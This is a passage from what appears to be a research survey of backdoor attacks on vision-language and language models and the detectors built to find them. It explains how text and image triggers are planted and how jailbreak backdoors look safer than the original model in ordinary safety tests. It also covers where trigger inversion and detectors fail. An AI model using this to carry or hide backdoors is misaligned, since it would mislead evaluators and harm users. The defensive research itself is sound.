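| Refuse to answer | 100 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Add the attacker's text to a normal answer | 100 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Obey harmful requests (jailbreak) | 99.7 | 32.3 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Swap one concept for another | 73.0 | 17.1 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 74.2 |
| Describe a picture of the attacker's choosing | 98.4 | 0.6 | 93.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

Text triggers work almost every time, except in attacks that swap concepts. Patches mostly fail at this poisoning rate. (The 32.3% for jailbreaks counts as a failure too, because the original LLaVA already obeys 35.6% of the harmful requests.) Patterns covering the whole image work well on LLaVA but less reliably on Qwen2.5-VL, where the blended pattern's success rate ranges from 30% to 72%. With 5% of the data poisoned, the patch also works on LLaVA, reaching 99.3% for refusals.

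In models trained with both triggers, the text trigger alone activates the backdoor about as often as the two together, and the image trigger alone never does. Many backdoors that look dual-key are therefore ordinary text backdoors, as in the question answering models that Walmer and colleagues trained without counter-examples.

The LLaVA models with a text-triggered jailbreak backdoor comply with none of the harmful requests when the trigger is missing, so they would look safer than the original model in an ordinary safety test. The training data presumably paired similar requests with refusals whenever the trigger was absent.

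### Why trigger inversion is harder

A defender who suspects a particular target text y can still search for an input change that minimises

loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | changed input, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the text. But the defender can't repeat this for every possible target, as TIJO does with a fixed list of answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ texts that are ten tokens long.

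Some backdoors also have no fixed target text. A jailbroken model writes a different reply to each harmful request, and a model that swaps concepts changes one word in an otherwise normal answer. Ge and colleagues include an attack that makes the model describe images in a persuasive but misleading way, and no particular sentence would reveal it. BAIT, the TrojAI method that guesses how the target output begins, needs the target to be a fixed text. *BackFlush* (2026) similarly objects that SANDE, another method for text-only models, requires the defender to know the harmful output and struggles when the outputs vary.

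Trigger inversion can still work if the defender knows what kind of change to look for. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), the backdoor makes a text-only model write longer answers. The better of two search methods recovered the trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, while the other recovered it in 7 to 19.

Guo and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to three vision-language models. The adapted method classified about 90% of the models correctly when the trigger was a simple patch. When the trigger was a change in the image's colours, accuracy fell to 50–56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

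### Where the backdoor sits

*BackdoorVLM* also compares attacks that train different parts of the model, using a patch as the trigger and poisoning 5% of the training data. Attacks that make the model refuse succeeded 99.8% of the time when only the encoder was trained and 99.6% when only the language model was trained. Training only the encoder worked better for making the model describe a different picture (85.6% against 45.7%), while training only the language model worked better for swapping concepts (64.0% against 41.4%). A detector that examines only one component can therefore miss an effective backdoor in another.

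The location of the backdoor also doesn't determine which input can activate it. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in 13 public models using only text and left the vision encoders unchanged. In most cases, they could then activate the backdoors through the image, with no trigger word in the question.

This is possible because the projector turns image patches into vectors that the language model processes as if they were words. If part of a picture produces a vector close enough to the trigger word's embedding, the language model responds as if the word were there. The search for such a picture succeeded on five of the eight models used to test its efficiency. Early tests suggest that models using cross-attention, a design that keeps image and text vectors apart, are more resistant.

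Confirming that the vision encoder is identical to the official release therefore does not show that images are safe. However, a defender might be able to search for word and image triggers at once by adjusting the vectors entering the language model, much as TIJO adjusts the object detector's output. The search would still need a target output.

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in the projector, which people often fine-tune while leaving the rest of the model frozen. They subtracted the official weights from the backdoored projector's weights and found the five main directions of the change, then did the same for a clean fine-tuned model. For all six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, most directions were within 30° of the clean model's, but one was more than 70° away. Removing that direction disabled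 the backdoor, which is good evidence that the backdoor depends on it.

The singular values of the change were nearly the same in the trojaned and clean models. The LoRA detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues might therefore miss backdoors like these, since four of its five measurements depend only on singular values. However, the two studies trained different parts of different models.

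Comparing directions requires a clean fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues approximate one by training the official weights on a few clean examples, and two training steps were enough to find almost the same unusual direction. They use the comparison to repair suspect models. It would need further testing as a detector, because a clean model fine-tuned for another task might also have an unusual direction.

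### Measuring attention on clean images

EntropyScan, the detector by Ge and colleagues, compares how a suspect model and the official release distribute their attention over clean images. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) found that triggers attract attention in text-only models, as they do in CLIP-style encoders. But that effect occurs when the trigger is present, and EntropyScan needs the two models to differ on clean images. Ge and colleagues attribute such a difference to a disturbed alignment between images and text, but their only evidence for this explanation is that the difference can be measured.

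Each time the model writes a token, EntropyScan takes the attention weights on the image tokens in the language model's first layer and rescales them to add up to 1. If pⱼ is the share on image token j, the Tsallis entropy is

H = (1 − Σⱼ pⱼ^q) / (q − 1)

Ge and colleagues set q to 2, which reduces this to 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ², the chance that two image tokens drawn at random, in proportion to their attention, are different. With four image tokens and equal attention, H is 0.75. If one token gets 70% and the others 10% each, H is 0.48. Averaging H over the layer's attention heads and the generated tokens gives one number, E, for each image.

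(Ge and colleagues say they chose this entropy for its sensitivity to the tail of the distribution. With q = 2, squaring shrinks small weights the most, so the largest weights matter more. The choice may still be right, since it did better in their tests than two other entropies.)

The defender computes E for 200 clean photographs on both models and standardises it:

z = (E − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of E on the official release. Each photograph's deviation is |z − m|, where m is the official release's median z. The detector computes A, the chance that a random photograph has a larger deviation on the suspect model than a random photograph has on the official release. It flags the suspect model if A is at least 0.8.

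Two identical models would give an A of 0.5. If the entropies were normally distributed with the same spread on both models, the suspect's average would have to shift by about 1.7 standard deviations for A to reach 0.8. The check takes about 4.4 seconds on four graphics cards.

### How well EntropyScan works

Ge and colleagues report testing 96 trojaned models and 96 clean ones. They fine-tuned each clean model with the same settings as its trojaned counterpart, but without poisoned data. The attacks were:

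- ShadowCast, which adds a faint change to the whole image and makes the model either name the wrong thing or describe it misleadingly
- ImgTrojan, which uses particular images as triggers for two kinds of jailbreak
- VL-Trojan, which uses image and text triggers to make the model say that the image shows a banana

EntropyScan was compared with activation clustering, an older method adapted to use the same official release. Activation clustering checks whether the two models' internal representations of the images fall into separate groups.

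| Attack | Model | EntropyScan recall | Clustering recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast, wrong name | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.875 | 0.094 |
| ShadowCast, misleading description | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.938 | 0.000 |
| ImgTrojan, first jailbreak | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| ImgTrojan, second jailbreak | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| VL-Trojan, each of four vision encoders | Otter-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 |

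EntropyScan raised no false alarms, so its precision is 1.000 in every row. This is meaningful because a detector that reacted to any fine-tuning would have flagged the matched clean models. The perfect score on VL-Trojan is less informative, since clustering also caught every model. ShadowCast is the most informative test, and EntropyScan does far better on it than the older method.

The column labelled "F1" in the original table contains the plain average of precision and recall, so clustering gets 0.500 instead of 0 for the attack where it caught nothing.

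The "AUC" column doesn't measure how well EntropyScan separates trojaned models from clean ones. In the first row it is 0.852, but EntropyScan catches 87.5% of the trojaned models there without a false alarm, so its AUC must be at least 0.875. The column probably contains the average of A, which would put the typical model in that row only a little above the 0.8 threshold. Ge and colleagues don't explain why the recall figures imply more than 96 trojaned models in total.

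The lowest poisoning rate in the collection is 0.01%, or only about one or two examples in the training sets for ImgTrojan and VL-Trojan. EntropyScan still detected all of the ImgTrojan and VL-Trojan models poisoned at that rate. Another group should try to reproduce this result, because it is surprising that so few examples could noticeably change attention on unrelated photographs. EntropyScan does worse on weakly poisoned ShadowCast models, and an attacker who knows about the method can somewhat reduce the signal it detects.

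Matched training settings may also make the test easier than real use. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for text-only models that compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean fine-tuned models. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's change in weights removed both false alarms. EntropyScan measures attention instead of weights, but it could also wrongly flag clean models trained with unusual settings.

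### Looking for a word that keeps coming back

HalluProbe, the detector by Guo and colleagues, needs no official release. It uses the tendency of vision-language models to describe things that aren't in the picture, known as hallucination. If poisoned examples repeatedly train a model to write "dog", the model becomes slightly more likely to write "dog" about any picture. A clear image normally overrides this tendency, so HalluProbe adds noise until a person could make out only the outlines. It then chooses each token by

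new score = 2 × (score with the noisy image) − (score with the clear image)

This favours words that the model would write without good evidence from the image. HalluProbe also generates a second description with a method that suppresses hallucinations, and keeps only the words missing from it. In one example, a trojaned model writes about a skiing dog in the first description but correctly describes a skier in the second.

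The detector pools these words over 100 images. Its suspicion score is the most common word's share of the pool minus the next most common word's share. If "dog" made up 6% of the pooled words and the next most common word made up 2%, the score would be 0.04, above the threshold of 0.023. Guo and colleagues set the threshold on a separate group of LLaVA-NeXT models with patch backdoors, then used it unchanged for two other models and five other attacks.

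HalluProbe was tested on six attacks against InternVL2.5-8B, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with 24 trojaned and 24 clean models for each combination of attack and base model. The published precision and recall imply that it caught 405 of the 432 trojaned models, or 94%. It did best on the simple patch and VLOOD, catching 71 of 72 trojaned models for each, and worst on the colour change, catching 61 of 72.

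HalluProbe wrongly flagged the same number of clean models for every attack, two of 24 each for InternVL and Qwen and one of 24 for LLaVA-NeXT. Guo and colleagues probably reused the same clean models each time. If so, they tested 72 clean models in total, and HalluProbe flagged five of them, or about 7%.

HalluProbe suits attacks that plant one word. If the target were a whole sentence, all of its words might recur equally often, and the gap between the two most frequent would be small even though the pooled words made the backdoor obvious. A jailbreak might not produce a recurring word. HalluProbe could also raise false alarms on specialised models, since a clean model trained only on chest X-rays might mention lungs whatever it is shown.

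### Comparing two suppliers' models

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who pays two independent companies to each train a model for the same task. The customer supplies the clean training data, then looks for an image patch that the two models process differently.

To compare models with different designs, the method uses centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Each model's representations of a set of images give a table showing how similar every pair of images is, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree. The search adjusts a patch to make CKA low and to force the target output, with a penalty that keeps the patch small. (The published formula has the wrong sign for the first aim, so anyone reproducing the method should follow the text instead.)

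A clean model may also react strongly to some patch, so the customer fine-tunes both models on a tenth of the clean data and tries the recovered patch again. If the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the method labels the model trojaned, on the assumption that clean training weakens a planted backdoor. In one set of tests, this step cut the false positive rate from 20% to zero on LLaVA and from 30% to zero on MiniGPT-4.

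LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are the only two text-generating models in the experiments, which also cover CLIP, a version of CLIP with learned prompts, and ordinary image classifiers. Reported detection rates are 90% to 95% on LLaVA, with false positive rates up to 10%, and 80% to 90% on MiniGPT-4, with no false positives. The paper's text gives a detection rate of 100% for both, but its tables do not support this. The main LLaVA tests used ten clean and ten trojaned models per attack. SEER, which needs only one model, detected 80% to 85% in the same tests, so the second supplier improved detection by roughly 10 percentage points.

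The method may not solve the problem of the unknown target. For models that generate text, the search formula contains the attacker's target output, and Wang, Liang and colleagues don't explain how a customer would learn that output. The comparison could also fail if both companies started from the same trojaned encoder, because the two models might then react to the trigger in the same way.

The search changes only the image, although text triggers are easier to plant in these models. It might still find some text backdoors, since Wang, Yang and colleagues could activate theirs through images. But the *Lie Detector* experiments include no backdoor planted through text alone.

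## Why do some clean models look trojaned?

Several of the detectors described so far flag clean models, sometimes because those models contain natural backdoors, which are shortcuts learned during ordinary training. A trigger search finds these as easily as planted backdoors. Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on what the defender wants to know.

### How ordinary data leaves a shortcut

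A classifier learns whatever features predict the labels in its training data. If a feature appears almost only in one class, it can outweigh everything else in a picture. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) gives the example of tennis balls in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. An attacker can add a tennis ball to a picture of something else, and the classifier tends to label the picture "tennis ball", even if nobody has tampered with the training data.

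Similar classes also produce shortcuts. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) downloaded a clean ImageNet classifier and found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made the classifier label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak.

Detectors usually treat only small triggers as suspicious, because large ones work on any classifier, even a clean one. But planted triggers can also be large, and in TrojAI's second round they covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS, a trigger inversion method, search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it could produce over 400 false alarms on 552 clean models.

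Natural triggers can also be smaller than planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a patch covering 0.9% of the image that made a clean classifier give one chosen answer for 94% of 50,000 photographs. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a clean model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

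One study searched 56 normally trained models and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing detectors found at most 65. The count is high partly because the search allowed many kinds of image change, including warping, colour styles and patterns that differ from picture to picture. The study attributes the backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data.

### Cases in multimodal models

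When Sur and colleagues ran TIJO, their joint search for a word and an image trigger, on TrojVQA, some clean models reached a loss of almost zero, which is a sign of natural backdoors. Two versions of a design called BAN and the efficient version of Bottom-Up Top-Down were the most prone to this. Recovered triggers also worked best in trojaned models that used efficient Bottom-Up Top-Down, so that architecture may be easy to steer. A near-zero loss doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the model, since there may be no photograph that has the same effect as TIJO's image trigger.

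Wang and colleagues found something similar in OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder while building AMDET, which searches for an embedding that makes all the tokens in a sentence alike. When they combined the embedding with different descriptions in an image generator, it produced nearly the same picture each time, as if the rest of the text were missing. They compare this to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes a model err on almost any input.

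The best evidence of how a natural backdoor might form in such a model comes from its training data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained a CLIP model on CC3M, a public set of captioned web images. They then ranked the images by how isolated their embeddings were. In its simplest form, the score for an image q is

score = average over its k nearest neighbours o of [ d(q) / d(o) ]

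where d is the distance from an image to its own k-th nearest neighbour. A score well above 1 means that q sits in a much emptier region than its neighbours do. Poisoned images score high when they are rare, because few of the other images in a random batch resemble them.

Nobody had poisoned this copy of CC3M, but the top of the ranking included many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They appear 798 times, in about 0.03% of the dataset. Like poisoned data, they repeatedly pair one visual pattern with one text. In the same study, poisoning only 0.01% of the data with a patch gave an attack success rate of 100%.

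Huang and colleagues then used an adapted version of Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger for the cakes. When they pasted it onto ImageNet photographs, it succeeded 92.4% of the time on their own model. A trigger recovered from a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, succeeded 98.9% of the time.

They conclude that the public model learned the unintended backdoor in CC3M. But that model was trained on CC12M, a larger dataset, so the conclusion holds only if CC12M contains similar pictures. A high success rate doesn't prove that the model learned the backdoor, because Neural Cleanse often succeeds on clean models too. Running the same search for an ordinary caption would show how much of the effect comes from the cakes.

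### What TrojAI measured

Reese and colleagues started by taking every team's best detector in each of TrojAI's first 12 rounds and listing the clean test models that at least half of the detectors mistook for trojaned. They found 126 such models out of 1,730 (7%), and the share in a single round ranged from 1% to 14%.

In the second round, the estimate depends heavily on the method. Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models for building detectors had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Yet only 2 of its 72 clean test models misled half of the teams. The best detectors had probably learned to discount natural triggers by then.

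The misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its input, though this was not true in every round. In round 5, where the models classified reviews, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same one of the 11 datasets, a set of Amazon grocery reviews. That dataset may create shortcuts in the models, or it may confuse the detectors because it is unlike the others. Reese and colleagues did not establish which, and they did not confirm that the misjudged models contained natural backdoors.

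They looked for such weaknesses directly in round 11, which consisted of traffic sign classifiers. They optimised small patches, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, to force a consistent wrong answer. On trojaned models, some of these patches were copies of the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models, and none succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always succeeded. (The paper's sentence reporting the 80% limit seems to be missing a "not", since as printed it contradicts the results for the recovered triggers.) Black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs were less effective than optimised patches, so the content of the patch mattered.

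Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are milder than planted backdoors. This fits their data, but Tao and colleagues found much stronger natural triggers in models from public repositories. The round 11 models had some adversarial training, which may explain part of the difference. Reese and colleagues also conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. Round 11 offers less support for this, because only 1 of its 108 clean models misled half of the teams, which left hardly any false alarms for natural weaknesses to explain.

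A natural weakness need not be a patch. Reese and colleagues fine-tuned a model to recognise about 60 kinds of place in satellite images, and measured

effect = P(error | circumstance z, class y) − P(error | circumstance z′, class y)

For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other hours by 14 standard errors. Choosing the time window with the largest difference exaggerated the result, but not nearly enough to account for the whole difference. The hour may not be the cause, though, because pictures taken at a given hour may come disproportionately from certain regions, and location had an equally large effect.

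No comparable measurement exists for large language models. The TrojAI report defines natural trojans in them as harmful behaviour learned from biases or accidental patterns in untampered data, but its experiments measure attention in deliberately poisoned versions of LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2.

### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

EX-RAY, the method by Liu and colleagues, separates the two by examining which features make up the trigger. For a trigger that makes a classifier label pictures of class V as class T, it finds two sets of neurons. Swapping the first set's activity between pictures of V and pictures of T swaps the model's answers. Swapping the second set's activity between pictures of V with and without the trigger does the same. If the sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that normally distinguish V from T, and EX-RAY labels it natural.

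On TrojAI's rounds 2 to 4, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from ABS, but missed backdoors rose by up to 30%. It needs classes to compare, so it can't check a CLIP-style encoder directly.

AMDET examines the shape of the loss around the recovered embedding v instead. It computes the loss at nearby points

v + α·δ + β·η

where δ points downhill, η is at right angles to it, and α and β set the distance. The result is a surface over a flat grid. At each point, AMDET estimates how the surface curves in its two main directions (the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives). A bowl such as x² + y² curves upwards in both directions everywhere, so 100% of its curvatures are positive. A saddle such as x² − y² scores 50%. AMDET flags an encoder only if at least 80% are positive.

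Wang and colleagues justify this with the standard approximation for a small step Δ,

L(v + Δ) ≈ L(v) + ∇L·Δ + ½·ΔᵀHΔ

where ∇L is the slope at v and H the matrix of second derivatives. They argue that backdoor training makes v a true minimum. The slope is then zero and the last term is positive in every direction, which gives a smooth basin. In a clean model, training never aimed at v, so some slope remains and the curvature is irregular.

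The argument has a gap because backdoor training adjusts the encoder's weights, while AMDET's search adjusts v in clean and trojaned models alike. A long enough search could reach the bottom of a basin in either kind of model. AMDET makes only two passes through its sentences, so the filter may partly measure how quickly the search converges.

The table shows the results at different thresholds. The last column is the share of clean encoders flagged, assuming equal numbers of clean and trojaned ones.

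| Positive curvatures required | Precision | Recall | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.43% | 100% | 58% |
| 70% | 68.96% | 100% | 45% |
| 80% | 75.65% | 97.33% | 31% |
| 90% | 78.41% | 90.11% | 25% |

A stricter threshold raises precision and lowers recall. (The paper's text mistakenly says the reverse.) Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% removes almost half of the false alarms and barely lowers recall. At 90%, the filter misses another 7% of the backdoors and still flags a quarter of the clean encoders as trojaned. Smooth basins are evidently common in clean encoders too, so the filter removes only some of the false alarms.

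### Sabotage or weakness?

Liu and colleagues treat natural triggers as false warnings. They argue that two similar birds will always be easy to confuse, and that nobody should blame the model's maker for that. They would have users reject a sabotaged model outright but use a naturally weak one with care. They also found planted backdoors easier to repair than natural weaknesses.

Tao and colleagues take the opposite view. They define a backdoor by four properties: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger produces the attacker's answer, the same trigger works on most inputs, and a person would still classify the altered input correctly. The definition does not require intent. They compare natural backdoors to software bugs, which are dangerous whether or not someone planted them deliberately. All six people who wrote *EX-RAY* also worked on this later study, so the two positions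 are more answers to different questions than a dispute between rival groups.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without an assumption about what natural data or an attack looks like, a trigger is just another feature, so inspection alone can't show whether someone planted it. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The resulting classifier leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. This is a planted backdoor, yet the training data looks like an ordinary dataset in which some cats wear hats.

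They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning the one for which an extra example changes the model's output most. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

In their summary, Reese and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit "natural trojans" just like planted ones. But in their technical chapter on image models, they prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model.

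A natural backdoor is a false alarm for a buyer investigating a supplier, since it isn't evidence of tampering. But if the question is whether a model can safely steer a car, whether an attacker can use the backdoor matters much more than where it came from. An attacker can use the "tomatoes" trigger because anyone can type the word. The embedding in OpenAI's CLIP is usable only if an attacker can insert embeddings directly or find real text with the same effect.

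The labels in model collections record whether someone planted a backdoor, so a detector trained on them learns to pass models whose backdoors arose naturally. That suits a buyer who is checking for tampering, but someone choosing a model for a car would want to see the recovered trigger before a filter discards it.

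## What happens to a detector when the attack changes?

Researchers build detectors around the attacks they know, but an attacker can use a different one. The trigger may be new, or the suspect model may have an unfamiliar architecture or task. The backdoor may be weaker than those in the collection, or the attacker may know how the detector works and design the backdoor to evade it. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from image classifiers and text-only language models, because few people have tested detectors this way on multimodal models.

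### New triggers

Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which sends a suspect model ten optimised queries, worked well on image classifiers with new triggers. The trigger patches in its shadow models covered at most 5 by 5 pixels. On larger triggers in shapes such as a heart and an apple, its AUC was 0.97 to 1.00 for handwritten digits and 0.89 to 0.98 for CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUC was at least 0.93 on two attacks that plant the backdoor without poisoning the training data.

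TrojAI's results were less encouraging. Rounds 2, 3 and 4 all used image classifiers, and Reese and colleagues tested the detectors submitted to each round on the models from the other two. One team's round 2 detectors did well on round 2, transferred slightly to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. Another team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4.

By round 4, one team had detectors that also worked well on round 2 and fairly well on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. But the teams had already worked on those earlier rounds, so the result doesn't show that the detectors could handle unseen attacks. The comparison also uses cross-entropy, so some detectors may have scored poorly because their probabilities were badly calibrated, not because they failed to rank the models correctly.

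Detectors also overfitted within a single round, memorising the labelled models they were built on instead of learning general signs of a backdoor. In round 4, three early submissions from one team did very well on the labelled models but poorly on both hidden sets, the test set and the withheld set. The team's next submission did worse on the labelled models and better on the hidden sets. Scores were not noticeably higher on the test set than on the withheld set, so teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions.

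*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much worse a detector does on a new attack. Its detector inspects LoRA adapters and similar add-ons for language models. It computes 16 numbers from the singular values of each attention head's weight change, in every layer, and gives them to a logistic regression. (Attention heads are the units that run in parallel within a layer's attention mechanism.) The adapters come from a public collection of 13,300, and the main tests use those for Llama-2-7B, a text-only model.

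They trained the detector on a mixture of attacks, then repeated the training with one attack left out and tested on that one.

| Attack | AUC, attack included in training | AUC, attack left out |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence as trigger | 0.983 | 0.936 |
| Rare word as trigger | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| Sentence structure as trigger | 0.987 | 0.878 |
| Writing style as trigger | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Alpaca, on instruction-following data | 1.000 | 0.635 |

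The average AUC for the first four attacks falls from 0.992 to 0.938. Given one clean and one backdoored adapter, the detector rates the clean one as more likely to be backdoored about 6% of the time, up from less than 1%. For Alpaca, it makes this mistake more than a third of the time, even though the training mixture included a different attack on similar data.

Training on more kinds of attack improved detection of some new attacks and worsened it for others. For the rare-word attack, the AUC was at best 0.872 after training on a single other attack, 0.926 after three, and 0.941 with the full mixture. For the sentence-structure attack, the AUC fell over the same steps, from 0.996 to 0.910 to 0.878. The 0.996 came from training on the writing-style attack alone, which a defender would have had no reason to choose in advance.

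Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the adapter detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had classified all 300 adapters correctly in its own evaluation. That performance did not carry over to a different collection. With one attack left out of training, the detector's average AUC was 0.468, which is no better than guessing. The new attack can't be the whole explanation, because on three attacks the detector scored only between 0.41 and 0.64 even when it was trained and tested on the same attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the version tested used 5 measurements instead of 20.

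The multimodal evidence on new triggers is more favourable, but it covers a narrow range of changes. With a threshold set on patch backdoors, HalluProbe still caught most models trojaned with five other attacks, though all of these tests suited its method, which looks for a recurring word. AMDET, the detector for CLIP-style text encoders, found 93% to 97% of backdoors when Wang and colleagues planted them using three different measures of similarity. Neither detector learns from a large set of labelled models, so each has less to memorise. But a detector with a fixed rule fails when the rule's assumption is wrong, as single-modality trigger searches did on dual-key backdoors.

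### A new architecture or task

A detector can fail on a familiar attack if the suspect model's architecture differs from those the detector was trained on. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained Meta Neural Trojan Detection on small image classifiers for traffic signs. The detector's AUC was 0.98 on models of the same architecture and between 0.47 and 0.55 on three other architectures. Universal Litmus Patterns, which works in nearly the same way, fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.56.

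Both methods classify a model by its answers to fixed queries, and these answers also depend on the architecture. When the architecture changes, they can shift into a range that the classifier never met in training. The designers of Meta Neural Trojan Detection had reported better results, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.90 on classifiers of cats and dogs. They trained on five architectures and tested on a sixth, which probably explains much of the difference. (Each figure comes from only 32 test models.)

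*ArcGen* proposes a partial remedy. It passes the model's answers through an extra layer before classifying them, and trains a second network to predict the architecture from that layer's output. The extra layer is trained to make this prediction fail, which removes information about the architecture. Another training term makes the layer's outputs more similar for models that have the same backdoor but different architectures. In a test with 16,896 image classifiers, the method improved detection on unseen architectures by up to 42.5%.

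The additional term requires copies of the same backdoor in several architectures. TrojVQA includes these, since ten models with different architectures were trained on each of its poisoned datasets. It would be a good dataset for testing the method on multimodal models, if the queries could be adapted to include both an image and a question.

Ordinary differences in training can hurt a detector's performance as much as a new architecture. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reproduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection and then trained the clean test models on CIFAR-10 for eight epochs instead of four. The AUC dropped from 0.96 to 0.50, even though the trigger and architecture were unchanged.

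Qiu and colleagues found that the meta-classifier gives high suspicion scores to any thoroughly trained model. In the original tests, the trojaned models looked thoroughly trained because a backdoor is easy to learn, while the clean models had stopped training early. When Qiu and colleagues tested 40 fully trained models of another architecture, the AUC was 0.43. It fell to 0.13 when the clean models had trained for twice as long as the trojaned ones, which means the detector usually ranked clean models as more suspicious than trojaned ones.

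The threshold was also a problem. With the threshold set at the median score of the shadow models, as a defender might set it, the detector classified only 50% to 53% of test models correctly. This happened even in the original set-up, where its AUC was high. The test models had trained on far more data than the shadow models, and nearly all scored on the same side of the threshold.

The TrojAI evaluators found the same sensitivity in other detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, many detectors were robust to different architectures and source datasets but extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of training passes and the model's accuracy. The robustness to architectures seems to contradict *ArcGen*, but the TrojAI teams probably had labelled examples of most of the architectures in their tests. The evidence is also sparse. In one round, the evaluators had about 300 models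 for some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

Detectors can also fail on new types of adapter. Pitzalis and colleagues left one type out of training at a time, and their detector's AUC stayed above 0.99 on four of the five types but fell to 0.263 on AdaLoRA, which varies the adapter's rank from layer to layer. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the detector had learned a real difference between clean and backdoored adapters, but that the difference is mostly reversed in AdaLoRA.

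#### When the number of classes changes

Trigger inversion needs no shadow models, yet it can also depend on the task. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest trigger for each class and measures how far the smallest of all is from the median:

anomaly index = |smallest − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

It flags a model if the index is above 2. Suppose a model has only two classes, whose triggers have sizes a and b. The median is halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and the index is

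(½·|a − b|) / (1.4826 × ½·|a − b|) = 1/1.4826 = 0.67

Qiu and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse will pass every two-class model, however obvious the backdoor, because the trigger sizes cancel out of its anomaly score when there are only two. CLIP-Inspector also looks for one class that stands out from the rest, so it would probably work poorly with very few classes too.

Neural Cleanse also did badly on deep networks. Qiu and colleagues tested it on eight combinations of architecture and dataset, with one clean and one trojaned model for each, and it classified both models correctly for only one combination. In the deeper networks, the triggers it recovered looked more like the target class than like the planted patch. One pair of models per combination is a small test, but the attack was a simple patch of the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

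#### Moving between kinds of data

Larger changes of task usually require a new detector. Reese and colleagues report that methods for images often failed on language, and that TrojAI teams needed significant work to adapt to each new domain even when the general approach stayed the same. The multimodal detectors needed similar rework. TIJO runs its image search on the object detector's output instead of on pixels, and AMDET searches for an artificial embedding instead of words.

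AMDET's results also suggest that architecture affects detection in multimodal models, since it misses more of the trojaned encoders based on SigLIP than of those based on CLIP and LongCLIP. The average similarity between the embedding it recovers and the attacker's real target is about 0.50 on SigLIP, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 on the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that SigLIP's training objective spreads its embeddings out more, which makes the search harder. Model size may matter less, since EntropyScan's average deviation score was 0.879 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and 0.871 on the 13-billion-parameter version.

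### Weaker backdoors

Model collections often leave out weak backdoors, but a weak one may be enough for an attacker. If a backdoor works on 16% of triggered inputs and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Reese and colleagues make the same point about models that an attacker can query many times or that have many users.

Ge and colleagues tested EntropyScan on weaker backdoors in LLaVA-1.5, using the ShadowCast attack at eight poisoning rates. They trained four models at each rate. The last column shows the average of A, EntropyScan's deviation score. The detector flags a model only if its score reaches 0.8.

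| Training data poisoned | Attack success rate | Average A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 16.2% | 0.766 |
| 0.28% | 21.9% | 0.773 |
| 0.57% | 48.8% | 0.836 |
| 0.86% | 73.4% | 0.883 |
| 1.42% | 81.4% | 0.914 |
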